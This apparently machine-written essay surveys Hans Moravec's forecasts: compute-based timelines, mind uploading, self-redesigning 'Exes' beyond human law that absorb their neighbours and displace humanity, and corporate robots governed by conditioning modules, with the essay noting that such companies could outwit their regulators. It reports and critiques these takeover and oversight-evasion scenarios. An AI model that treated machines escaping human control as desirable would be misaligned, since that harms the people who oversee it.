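# Hans Moravec's forecast of machine minds that spread through space and turn matter into computation

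## Who Hans Moravec was and what his forecast assumed

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who forecast that intelligent machines would overtake people, leave Earth and spread through space, turning the matter they reached into computation. He made this forecast between 1978 and 1999 in essays and two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He was born on 30 November 1948 in Kautzen, Austria, and moved to Montreal in 1953. At ten he built his first robot from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists degrees from two Canadian universities, nine years at Stanford and, from 1980, a career at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a maker of vision-guided industrial robots.

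His doctoral project at Stanford was a television-equipped cart that a large computer steered by remote control. He told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, that by 1979 the cart could reach its destination three times out of four but needed five hours to travel 90 feet. Meanwhile, chess programs were beating most people who played them. Moravec concluded that seeing and moving, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, take vastly more computation than reasoning, which is recent and which people do badly. Later writers call this Moravec's paradox.

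*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) sets out most of the forecast in order. Robots reach human ability by about 2040 and take over all the work. Humanity retires on taxes that voters levy on fully automated companies. The companies set up research divisions in space, and some of these divisions survive after their parent firms fail. Moravec called these surviving divisions "Exes", along with former humans who have given up Earth and their legal standing as people. Exes are free intelligences beyond the reach of human law. They redesign themselves repeatedly, trade, merge and absorb slower neighbours until thought has replaced "coarse physical nature". In the 1995 interview, Moravec added that a sphere of computing matter, which he called cyberspace, would expand toward Earth, and that humanity would probably not last long after that. His texts differ on what finally happens to humanity. He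 welcomed all of these developments because he regarded the machines as humanity's children.

Moravec assumed that computing power determines when machines will match people, that a mind can be moved out of its brain, and that machines will design their own successors.

### Computing power as the clock

To predict when human-level machines would arrive, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He based his estimate on the retina, a part of the nervous system that anatomists understand well. Its circuits detect edges and motion in an image, as robot vision programs do. In 1993 he estimated that a computer would need a billion computations a second to do a retina's work at the same speed, which was the power of an average supercomputer at the time. He scaled this up to ten trillion a second for the whole brain.

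Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, showed the working. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient vision program spends about 100 instructions on one such detection. So:

1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or a hundred trillion instructions a second. The retina figure had not changed since 1993, but the brain figure was ten times higher because he now multiplied by 100,000 instead of 10,000. If computers double in power every one to two years, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by only three to seven years.

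The multiplication assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina. Moravec offered one outside check, based on Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because no independent evidence sets the fraction at a thirtieth, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

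Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend in computer prices to lay out a schedule for four generations of "universal robots", mass-produced machines that run different programs for different chores, as personal computers do. *Rise of the Robots*, his December 1999 article, kept the sequence and raised the computing power ratings.

| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS in 1993 | MIPS in 1999 | Animal comparison in 1993 | New ability |
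|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | Perceiving, handling things, getting about |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning about the simulation |

The early generations of robots would respond differently if, for example, a step in a recipe failed because the worktop was too small. The owner of a first-generation robot would have to drop the task, rearrange the kitchen or find new software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then probably find its own solution. The third generation would rehearse in simulation and usually succeed at the first physical attempt. The fourth could take a general instruction in ordinary language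 and write the detailed program for itself. In the 1993 column, Moravec rated his "human-class" robot at 3 million MIPS, less than a third of the figure he had just given for a human brain, but by 1999 the two figures agreed.

Moravec admitted that he had been wrong about dates before. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected an array of cheap microcomputers to reach human equivalence by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he recalculated and added twenty years. He collected a hundred data points on past computers and did the retina comparison only after that.

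Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He imagined a conversation with Moravec in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much is known about how minds work, and how much computing power is needed given that knowledge. Graphs exist for the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and almost nobody knows anything about the third. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to invalidate the prediction. Yudkowsky granted that Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly perfect, since supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second in 2008 and Moravec had predicted 2010.

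Several readers replied under the post that Moravec had never predicted strong AI for 2010. The commenter gwern pointed out that Moravec had expected only cheap hardware of human-level power in the 2020s, and had not committed to how long capable systems would take after that. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten years pass. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and quoted the passage he thought was the source of the 2010 date. In it, Moravec expected that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike mind before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of large effects somewhere between those years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went back to *Mind Children* and found that Moravec had predicted human-equivalent power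 on a personal computer in forty years, and machines ahead of people in every important way within fifty.

The readers have the stronger case about the date. The passages that Christiano and Kokotajlo cited come from the 1988 book, so a later revision cannot explain them. Moravec's own reasoning also supports their reading. He argued in the 1998 article that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would not arrive until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

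The objection about method still stands after the correction. Moravec linked hardware to ability through examples from robot vision: 1 MIPS follows a white line, 10 MIPS tracks a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS follows a road. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, defended treating computing power as the main factor, arguing that it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that any quantity of hardware would make a 1960s-style chatbot compete with a modern language model. Chess data that Christiano posted there partly support both views. Modern algorithms would have cut the cost of the computing needed to win the 1995 computer chess championship about fiftyfold, and modern hardware would have cut it by far more than a thousandfold. Better software matters more for reaching the playing strength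 of 2015, because the old programs barely improve with more hardware. Computing power therefore looks like a precondition with a roughly predictable date, but Moravec could not read from his graph how long the result would take to follow. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers had the power of a whole brain.

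### Minds as patterns

If machines overtake people on the schedule Moravec forecast, people become spectators. Moravec found this prospect annoying, and in a 1986 talk, *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he proposed a way to keep up, which he called transmigration or mind transfer. Later writers call it uploading.

Moravec imagined a conscious patient lying beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans a clump of about a hundred neurons, and writes a program that models what the clump does. It runs the program on the computer with the same inputs the neurons receive. Then it fits tiny relays around the clump and gives the patient a button that replaces the neurons with the simulation while pressed. The patient switches back and forth and feels no difference. The surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the disconnected clump, and repeats the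 process until the whole mind is running on the computer. The patient stays conscious throughout and never loses a train of thought. Moravec had been arguing along these lines since high school, when he asked a fellow student at what point the humanness would disappear if artificial parts replaced the neurons one by one.

The surgeon built the simulated clump to send the rest of the brain exactly the signals the real one would have sent. A patient who pressed the button would report no difference even if something other than signals had gone missing. So the test gives a doubter no new reason to think that signals are all there is to a mind.

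Moravec also described a quick version, in which a machine scans the brain in one go and builds a new person. Many people object that the result is only a copy and that the original is still in the old body, or dead. He called the view behind this objection *body identity*, the idea that a person is the particular stuff of a human body and survives only as long as that stuff continues. He proposed *pattern identity* instead, which locates the person in "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". On this view, the person survives as long as the process continues, whatever machinery runs it.

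Moravec's test case was a matter transmitter that takes a traveller apart atom by atom, sends the description down a wire and has a duplicate built from atoms at the other end. This kills the traveller if a person is a body, but only moves them if a person is a pattern. On the pattern view, if two receivers pick up the signal, both of the people who step out are the traveller. Moravec compared a person to a sentence such as "I am not jelly", which is still one message when printed in a thousand books and lasts until the final copy is gone and nobody can reconstruct it from memory. He conceded that a person is also a process, so two running copies gradually become different. On his account, destroying one copy the instant it arrives kills nobody, but destroying it after both have lived for a year is murder. He could not say when during that year it becomes murder, and thought the question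 about as hard as when a fetus becomes a person.

The argument depends mostly on comparing a person to a sentence, and that comparison is its weak point. Nobody minds the loss of one printed copy of a sentence because the copy itself has nothing to lose, but the two views disagree about whether the same is true of a person.

The forecast depends only partly on pattern identity. Orphaned company divisions would spread through space whether or not it is true, but it determines whether any human being goes with them. If body identity is right, an Ex who "used to be" a woman in Pittsburgh is a machine with a dead woman's memories. If pattern identity is right, the Ex is still that woman, and she has gained some practical advantages for life in space. A laser can send her from one computer to another, and a stored copy can replace her after an accident, though it would lack any memory of what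 she did after the copy was made.

### Machines that design their successors

*The Age of Robots* only briefly covers the step from human ability to something far beyond it. A fourth-generation robot can turn a broad statement of purpose into a working program, and Moravec's examples of such purposes include "make more robots" and "make a smarter robot". From then on, each generation designs the next. The earlier generations lead up to this by gradually taking over the manufacturer's work. Human-supervised supercomputers at the factory handle a task for one generation, and the next generation does it on board, starting with learning, then simulation, then programming. Robots can also copy what they learn, which animals cannot, so training one machine is enough to teach all the others.

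He had some evidence that the loop had already started. In 1998 he wrote that computer workstations were automating more and more of the steps in designing computers, and that the time needed to develop a new generation had shrunk from two years at the start of the 1980s to under nine months. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2050 robot scientists would have discovered most of what science knew. His forecast about the Exes depends on the loop continuing much longer, with the Exes still improving after humans have stopped doing any of the engineering. A few decades of faster computer design, with people in charge throughout, cannot show that this would happen.

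As of December 2026, events have not followed the order Moravec forecast. Reasoning, which he expected from the robots of the 2030s, has advanced in software without a body, while general-purpose household robots, which he expected by 2010, lag well behind. He had already moved some dates back by around 2000, when his talk slides, *Robots*, put robots for most simple chores at 2020. The lag contradicts his timetable but fits his view that perception and movement are the hard part. People now also try to measure how much machines contribute to building their successors. METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models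 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share drops below half once one counts the extra computing power used in experiments, which would fit Moravec's emphasis on hardware.

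## The first version, 1978 to 1988: a civilisation that turns lifeless matter into mind

The ending of Moravec's forecast already appears in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), an essay from his student years at Stanford. The essay is dated both July 1976 and "this version 1978", and it mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so some of the wording is later than July 1976. Moravec expected machines to think as well as people within about ten years, and he asked how they would affect the settlement of space.

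His argument was mostly about cost. A machine no cleverer than a person is cheaper to make and maintain, works without tiring, and needs no air, warmth or gravity. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) he compared the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon for $40 billion, with Viking, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. He pictured solar-powered factories in the asteroids whose robots would build more robots and factories. If these multiplied faster than they wore out, the system would grow exponentially. People would go into space too, in the habitats that Gerard O'Neill was then proposing, but colonies with fewer people per machine would grow faster. In the 1976 essay Moravec called the human share of such a colony a "parasitic drag" and expected the ratio of people to machines to approach zero, though he added in *The Endless Frontier* that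 the number of people would not necessarily fall.

Moravec did not think people could refuse. If the United States stopped developing technology, he wrote, it would fall to the Soviet military or to the economies of its trading partners. If all of humanity stopped, a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would eventually kill everyone. These are reasons to build capable successors, but they don't show that the successors would preserve anything of us. Moravec grew more confident on that point between the two essays. In the 1976 essay, the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. In *The Endless Frontier*, it "will certainly" do so, though he had added no argument.

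### The passage and its versions

Both essays offer mind transfer as a way for individuals to keep up. Moravec addressed it to "the egomaniacs among us". Once a mind is a program, it can merge its memories with those of its own copies and then of other people. Because nobody can carry all of civilisation's knowledge, Moravec expected people to keep replacing their own skills with better ones from elsewhere, until most of their memories came from others. Dolphins, elephants, whales and giant squid could join by the same method, and the simplest organisms could contribute the information in their DNA. Moravec described the end of this process in a passage that outlines the whole forecast and that he reused for more than a decade.

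| Text | What spreads | Other such "bubbles" | When two meet | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Today's Computers*, 1976, revised 1978 | A "super-consciousness" made from terrestrial life, and perhaps Martian and Jovian life | There may be some | Fusion | The universe becomes "an extended thinking entity" |
| *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | A "super-civilization" made from all solar-system life | There may be some | Fusion | The same, as "a prelude to even greater things" |
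| *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from *Mind Children* | A "supercivilization" made from all solar-system life | "Just possibly" | "A negotiated merger" | The same prelude |

In all three texts, the thing that spreads is "converting" lifeless matter into mind, and only the spelling changes, from "non-life" to "nonlife". The sentence also appears in the 1988 book, and Leithauser (1989) quoted it from there in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for the *New Yorker*.

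The changes are small, but they all allow for disagreement. A civilisation, unlike a single consciousness, can have many members who disagree. A negotiation needs two parties who might refuse, whereas fusion needs only a way to translate one set of memories into the other. Although he had changed the noun, Moravec still wrote in 1989 that a merger would require "only a translation scheme".

Moravec recommended mind transfer to people who wanted to survive in person, but the merging that follows undoes that survival. He wrote in *The Endless Frontier* that "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". In *After Life*, fragments of minds combine and separate again, some for long periods and others as "mere ripples". Pattern identity does not help much, because the pattern itself breaks up and its pieces pass among strangers. Moravec openly accepted this and compared it to sexual reproduction,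 in which each organism is a temporary bundle of genes.

### From genes to culture to machines

*Mind Children* puts the spread of mind at the end of a longer history. Its last three chapters cover how human minds could join the machines ("Grandfather Clause"), what would live among them ("Wildlife"), and how far they could go ("Breakout").

Moravec's history in *After Life* begins with DNA, in which he says evolution accumulated about a billion useful bits of human genetic information over some three billion years, discarding its failures along the way. Evolution then produced nervous systems that learn, which can try something new without growing a new body. Language let animals of one species pass on what they had learned, and foresight let them reject a bad plan before acting on it. Technical culture now rediscovers in years what took biological evolution millions of years. Culture still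 needs human bodies to carry it, but Moravec wrote that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture will then no longer depend on those bodies.

He called this change a genetic takeover, and used that name in a talk at a 1987 workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, published as *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1987). He was comparing it to a theory of how life began, which M. Mitchell Waldrop recounted at the start of his *New York Times* review, *The Souls of the New Machines* (1989). On that theory, carbon compounds gathered on crystals of clay and formed larger molecules, which eventually could reproduce without the clay. In Moravec's version, people are the clay. The analogy makes the takeover easy to picture, but it leaves out that people, unlike clay, have interests and can be wronged by being left behind.

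In "Grandfather Clause", Moravec described how people could avoid being left behind. A transferred mind has a speed control, and its owner turns it up a thousandfold, which leaves time to research whether a falling cup is worth catching. A month then contains about a century of experience. Boredom becomes a problem because it evolved to stop people wasting effort over minutes and hours, so Moravec expected that slowing its onset would be one of the first changes people made to themselves. Longer thoughts would then need a larger short-term memory, and further changes would follow. Someone who kept their identity by refusing to change would fall behind, which is why he wrote in the book that any mind seeking immortality must be ready to "adapt constantly from the inside".

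### Wild programs

Moravec expected the machines to share their world with parasitic programs. He started from a failure on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. According to a reader's account of *Mind Children*, a spontaneous error in one piece of data spread through the whole network in 1972 and brought it down. Nobody had written a virus. The network's own machinery copied the error, which is how a mutation succeeds in biology. Moravec reasoned that wherever there is enough copying, such accidents will keep producing programs that live off the system, and selection will improve them. He expected these programs to reproduce sexually, because mixing two programs yields the variety needed to fill new niches.

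Moravec used the prisoner's dilemma to consider whether the civilisation's members would cooperate. In this game, each of two players gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the same players meet repeatedly, a good strategy is "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Robots that expect to keep dealing with one another therefore have reason to cooperate. The reader adds that they need not extend this to people. The logic of the game supports that, because tit for tat rewards cooperation with partners who can return a favour or an injury, and slow, weak humans could do little of either.

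Cooperation can also end abruptly. *Let's Read* (2018), a blogger's summary of the book, gives Moravec's example of gut bacteria, which are usually harmless to their host. If many of them end up outside the gut, the host is probably injured and dying, so they gain more by multiplying at once than by keeping the host alive. Similarly, a program that is normally a partner might become a parasite in an emergency.

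The most dangerous wild program in the chapter is a message from space. A civilisation receives it, decodes it and feels drawn to build the machine it describes. The machine destroys the civilisation and builds transmitters that send the message on. Moravec offered this as one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe has had so long to produce them. An obvious objection is that this would fill the sky with transmitters, and astronomers have not detected any.

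The idea is a bigger problem for Moravec's own ending. If a stranger's message can kill the civilisation that runs it, merging memories with another expanding bubble is about the riskiest thing a civilisation could do. A translation scheme would increase the risk, since an untranslated message cannot infect anybody. Perhaps that is why he came to prefer a negotiated merger to fusion, though he gave no reason for the change.

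### Outlasting the universe, or leaving it

Moravec had already written in *The Endless Frontier* that a civilisation which grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever". This sounds impossible, because even a small risk, repeated endlessly, eventually comes true. But the risk need not stay the same. Suppose a civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of destruction in every thousand years. Its chance of lasting 21,000 years is below 1 per cent. Now suppose growth halves the risk each time, to 10 per cent in the second thousand years, 5 per cent in the third, and so on:

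0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

The product never falls below about 65 per cent, however long the series runs. Moravec expected the risk to fall because larger disasters are rarer, so a civilisation that has grown too large for asteroids and dying stars to destroy has few left to fear. The parasites in "Wildlife" count against this argument too, because they arise inside the civilisation and become more numerous as it grows.

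Even without accidents, a civilisation might run out of energy as the stars die. In *The Endless Frontier* Moravec hoped that an entity might survive the collapse or heat death of the universe if it could "restructure itself properly". For the book's version, *Let's Read* points to *Time without End* (1979), a paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, and describes the result as infinite computation in finite time and space. Dyson's argument actually requires endless time but only a finite amount of energy. The least energy needed to process one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so thinkers in a cooling universe can run slower and colder and use less energy for each thought. If each year of experience uses half as much energy as the last, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the energy used in the first year. The scheme works only if the surroundings keep cooling.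 Moravec could have taken this argument from Dyson's paper for his book, but he had already expressed the hope in his essay a year before the paper appeared.

"Breakout" then considers minds that leave their universe. Its example is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Under this simple rule, patterns in the grid can move, collide and carry out computations. Moravec imagined a grid so vast that intelligent creatures evolve in it. They discover the rule of their world, realise that a computer is running it, and try to reach whoever operates the computer. He inferred that minds in our universe might also find a way out if something similar lies beneath it.

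According to *MindChildren*, a 2003 web essay, he also spent four pages of the chapter on Hashlife, Bill Gosper's method for running Life very fast, and then applied it to our universe. Influence in Life travels at most one cell per step, so a block of 16 by 16 cells determines what its central 8 by 8 cells will do for the next four steps. The program stores that answer and looks it up whenever the same block recurs. It treats larger blocks the same way, which lets it skip enormous numbers of steps. Creatures in the grid would notice nothing, because the stored answer is the same one that slow calculation would have given.

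The escape is harder than it first seems because any computer can run the same rule, quickly or slowly, in order or in leaps. Even if the creatures know the rule perfectly, they can't learn anything about the machine from it. To escape, they need a fault in the machine or a sympathetic operator who is watching.

Elsewhere in the book, simulated people get help from outside. In a passage that Leithauser quotes, Moravec imagined a simulator made from a neutron star that models the entire surface of the Earth atom by atom and can run its history forwards and backwards. If pattern identity is true, the people in it are as real as anyone, "though imprisoned in the simulator". Visitors could enter by taking over a simulated body and bring inhabitants out by linking the inhabitants' minds to robots. The dead might return this way. In later writings, Moravec used the idea of such simulations to argue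 that we probably live in one.

An appendix to the book extends this idea. A sound can be described by the air pressure at each moment or by the strength of each pitch, and the two descriptions contain the same information. Any space can likewise be described in terms of frequencies. *Let's Read* explains that if the waves in a space interact in the right way, neighbouring frequencies can affect one another as neighbouring places do, and life might evolve among them. There are infinitely many such descriptions, so one region could host many unrelated worlds, each invisible to the rest.

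### The bush robot

To turn matter into mind, a civilisation needs hands that can rearrange matter at every scale. Moravec had designed a robot with such hands in *Bush Robots* (Moravec, 1980). He began with the worm, a stick that could barely move. Its descendants grew smaller sticks as legs and moved much better. The legs grew even smaller sticks as fingers, which could handle things. Moravec proposed continuing this pattern, with fingers on the fingers and more on those, until the robot looks like a tree whose twigs are too small to see.

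His worked example has twenty levels, and each branch carries two branches half its size:

- Number of fingertips: 2²⁰, or about a million
- Length of each: (½)²⁰ of the trunk, or about a millionth
- Mass of all the fingertips together: (2 × ⅛)²⁰ of the trunk, or about a trillionth

The ⅛ comes from halving a branch's length, width and thickness, which leaves an eighth of its volume. Small parts can also move faster, and Moravec estimated that the tips could oscillate a million times as fast as the trunk. Since every joint senses force, the robot could reach into a broken machine, feel the position of all the machine's parts at once and put them right. The twigs would draw power from batteries lower down the tree. A battery two levels below has 64 times the mass of one a twig could carry and serves four twigs, so each twig's share is 16 times what it could carry itself. To control the robot,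 each branch would pass parts of a plan to the branches above it, and a branch that could not carry out its part would report the failure back.

The version in *Mind Children*, as Waldrop describes it, has a yard-long stem that splits into two arms, then four fingers, then eight "fingerlets", and after forty doublings ends in about a trillion tips. The robot surgeon that transfers a mind to a computer uses a hand like this.

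In a later paper, *Robot Bushes*, Moravec extended the design to molecules. A stem one metre long with 30 levels of branching could end in a billion fingers, each a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) long. With 50 levels, it could end in a million billion fingers, each a nanometre long and small enough to place atoms. At each level, the branches are roughly two-thirds as long as those before them, rather than half. If each fork has two branches and this ratio is above about 0.71 (one divided by the square root of two), the total cross-section of the twigs grows from level to level until they collide. Other designers imagined swarms of free-floating molecular robots, each with its own power and instructions. Moravec's molecular fingers could be much simpler because the stem would supply both.

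Moravec was too hopeful about the date. In 1980 he suggested that if mechanical engineering improved as fast as electronics, a robot might gain one level a year and reach twenty "in perhaps fifteen years". Moravec, Easudes and Dellaert (1996) returned to the design for NASA in *Fractal branching ultra-dexterous robots (Bush robots)*. In a passage quoted in *Let's Read*, they called work on the theory "an amusing diversion" and expected no practical device for many decades. Moravec still kept the robot in his forecast, and a picture caption in *Robot*, *The juggler (side view)* (Moravec, 1998), calls it the "ultimate in physical bodies".

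Robert Forward borrowed Moravec's bush robot for the "Christmas Bush", a repair robot in his second novel, and Moravec printed Forward's draft in the 1980 paper. John McCarthy, who had led the Stanford laboratory where Moravec studied, thought Moravec's own book owed something to fiction. In a reader's report for the publisher, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication and told Moravec to credit the story "Waldo" with the first force-amplifying hand. *MindChildren* adds that Moravec readily acknowledged the influence of Forward and of another novelist, Vernor Vinge.

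The historian Steven Dick reports in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that MacGowan and Ordway had raised the larger idea of a universe full of machine intelligence in 1966. Moravec's 1976 essay doesn't include them in its long reference list, which is all zoology, neuroscience and electronics.

### What the 1988 book leaves out

Reviewers of *Mind Children* disagreed about what happens to people in it. Kirkus Reviews (1988) said that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had chosen symbiosis, with robot stand-ins for distant work and computer glasses that stop people getting lost. Waldrop concluded that humans are "simply to fade away". The book gives grounds for both readings. Much of it concerns machines that extend what a person can do, but Moravec also foresaw humanity pushed aside by cultural change and "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

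He had not yet worked out the steps between the two. The book has no protected human territory on Earth, no scheme for supporting people whose work machines have taken, and no Exes. It has wild programs that cooperate or cheat, but no economy in which free minds in space trade for matter and computing power. Moravec writes of "converting nonlife into mind" but does not say how much mind a given lump of matter would yield. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he described *Robot* as an expansion of *Mind Children* that would suggest arrangements for "a comfortable human existence in a fully automated economy".

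## The plan of 1993: humans retired on Earth, Exes sent into space

Moravec first described a human reserve on Earth in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). Machines would run the companies and do the research, and production would move into the solar system, "leaving behind a nature preserve subsidized from space". He gave the idea only a couple of sentences and did not explain why the machines would keep paying the subsidy. Two years later, in *The Age of Robots*, he addressed this with a system of taxes, laws and terms for leaving Earth. He published the essay in April 1994 in the proceedings of the first conference of the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. He repeated most of the plan almost word for word in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) and *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995), and it became the fifth chapter of *Robot*.

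### A pension that starts at birth

During the industrial revolution, factories put millions of home workers out of business, and shorter working hours eventually spread the remaining work among more people. Moravec thought that shorter hours could not solve the problem again, because robots would take over so much work that the working day would have to fall almost to zero. Nor could people support themselves by selling services to one another while robots grew the food and made the goods. A singer, for example, can buy food only if somebody who earns money from food pays to hear her, and robots would not do so.

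If people spend $100 a year on goods from automated firms that pay no wages, and the firms' owners spend only $20 a year on human services, the people who sell those services can buy only a fifth as much the next year. In what Moravec called "the ridiculous extreme", the owners spend nothing on human services, and the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

Dividends are one way for the money to return, since shareholders would still collect them when no one works. But then most people would live by serving a small class of hereditary owners, and Moravec expected them to vote against it. James Albus, who headed the automation division at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could get a similar result from Social Security, its public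 pension. It already moved money from workers to retired people, and he expected it to need a subsidy from general taxes once the baby boomers retired. Taxes on robot companies could pay that subsidy, and the government could then gradually lower the pension age to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that, "despite my free-market reflexes", he saw no answer except redistribution.

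In *Robot*, Moravec pictured the world's jobs as a triangle with low-paid work at its wide base. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upward until the last of them left through the top. The reviewer James Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, objected that computers were removing jobs from the middle, such as those of managers and skilled production workers, and leaving those that were too complex for machines or too low-paid to be worth automating. Case still expected most people to become unemployable at any wage, so they would need a pension under either forecast. Moravec told Blair that the scheme would take in displaced workers in descending age brackets. Automation need not displace older people first, so a thirty-year-old who lost a job could wait a long time for a pension.

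### Life in retirement

Moravec expected people to take to idleness easily. Hunter-gatherers in a good location could collect several days' food in an afternoon, and he blamed civilisation for making hard work routine. He thought a life supported by robots would better suit human instincts, and called it "paradise with plumbing". In his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that each advance had so far forced people to adapt further, but that machines could now do the adapting while people returned to something like village life.

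Big cities would thin out and large countries would matter less, because taxes on local industry could support a small community. People would form tribes, some based on a shared place and others only on a shared interest. Tribes of the second kind would meet over computer networks, as about ten million subscribers to the discussion system Usenet already did in 1993. Some tribes might imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do today, and others would experiment with customs stranger than any now known.

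His modern examples were Switzerland and the oil states of the Persian Gulf. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, oil money paid for foreign workers, and citizens had free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs or welfare. Moravec thought most of these citizens were happy simply to live their lives, and that the only threat to their stability came from poorer neighbouring countries. Iraq had invaded Kuwait less than three years before he wrote. The comparison fails on neighbours, because those of retired humans would be richer and far more intelligent than they were. It also fails on the labour force, because foreign workers do not become vastly more intelligent than their employers, as the machines would.

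Funding the plan was also a problem, because companies would operate all over the world while each tribe levied and shared out its own taxes. Moravec wrote in 1993 that tribes which taxed too heavily would drive companies away and learn "modesty of expectation". He also expected poor countries to catch up by offering industry sites and raw materials at a lower tax, since nobody would need a trained workforce any more. Case expected the reverse, because poor countries would lose cheap labour, their one advantage, and factories would move next to their customers. If he was right, a pension funded by local taxes would not reach the people who most needed it. Moravec told Blair that international rules, perhaps through bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank, could oblige a robot company to pay taxes to the people living wherever it settled.

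Moravec described harsher competition in his later book, *Robot*. According to *We, robots?*, a newspaper review of the book (Dewdney, 1999), he predicted that capitalism would end within a century because companies that paid their owners would lose to companies that did not. In 1993 he had still expected human owners to keep profiting under total automation. Without dividends, money can return to people only through taxes. Avoiding taxes gives a company the same advantage as not paying owners, so the pension is safe only if no company can escape taxes.

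### Laws inside the companies

Retired humans would have to keep control of companies much more intelligent than themselves. Moravec started from existing law, which lets a corporation own property and make contracts but gives it no right to life. Competitors can ruin it, and courts can dissolve it. Robots would have no vote, so humans alone would write the tax laws, and he expected the voters' main job to become protecting their retirement benefits.

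Moravec had few qualms about making robots serve humans. He argued that enslaving people takes force and constant vigilance because they inherit needs that make them resist, whereas a robot could be built to enjoy its role, as worker ants seem to be built for theirs. This argument is too broad, since it would equally excuse breeding humans who liked servitude. Moravec had also written in 1991 that robot slaves would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own" as they made more decisions for themselves. If so, a robot that enjoyed serving at first might later want something else.

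His main safeguard was to build the law into the machines' motives. In a company's mind, powerful reasoning and simulation programs would work out possible plans and their results. Much simpler "conditioning modules" would mark each result as good or bad, and their make-up would determine the company's character. For example, if the planner found that dumping waste in a river would save money, a conditioning module containing the law against dumping would mark that result as bad, so the company would not want to do it.

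Moravec compared these modules to the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. But he wanted to put in something much longer, perhaps the whole of corporate law together with human rights, with weightings to settle conflicts between rules. Several clauses would deal with particular dangers:

- Police clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue company, by refusing it services or by force.
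- Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make an overgrown company split into competitors.
- Limits on sales would stop companies from selling dangerous powers to people who wanted to harm others.
- A wider version of the police clauses might provide a planetary defence against threats from space.

Moravec expected companies designed this way to be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He also expected them to sometimes interpret the law creatively, so people would need a period of tuning to make them follow its intent. Tuning works only if people notice a bad interpretation in time to correct it. A company that reasons far better than its regulators might obey every clause and still do something they would have forbidden had they understood it.

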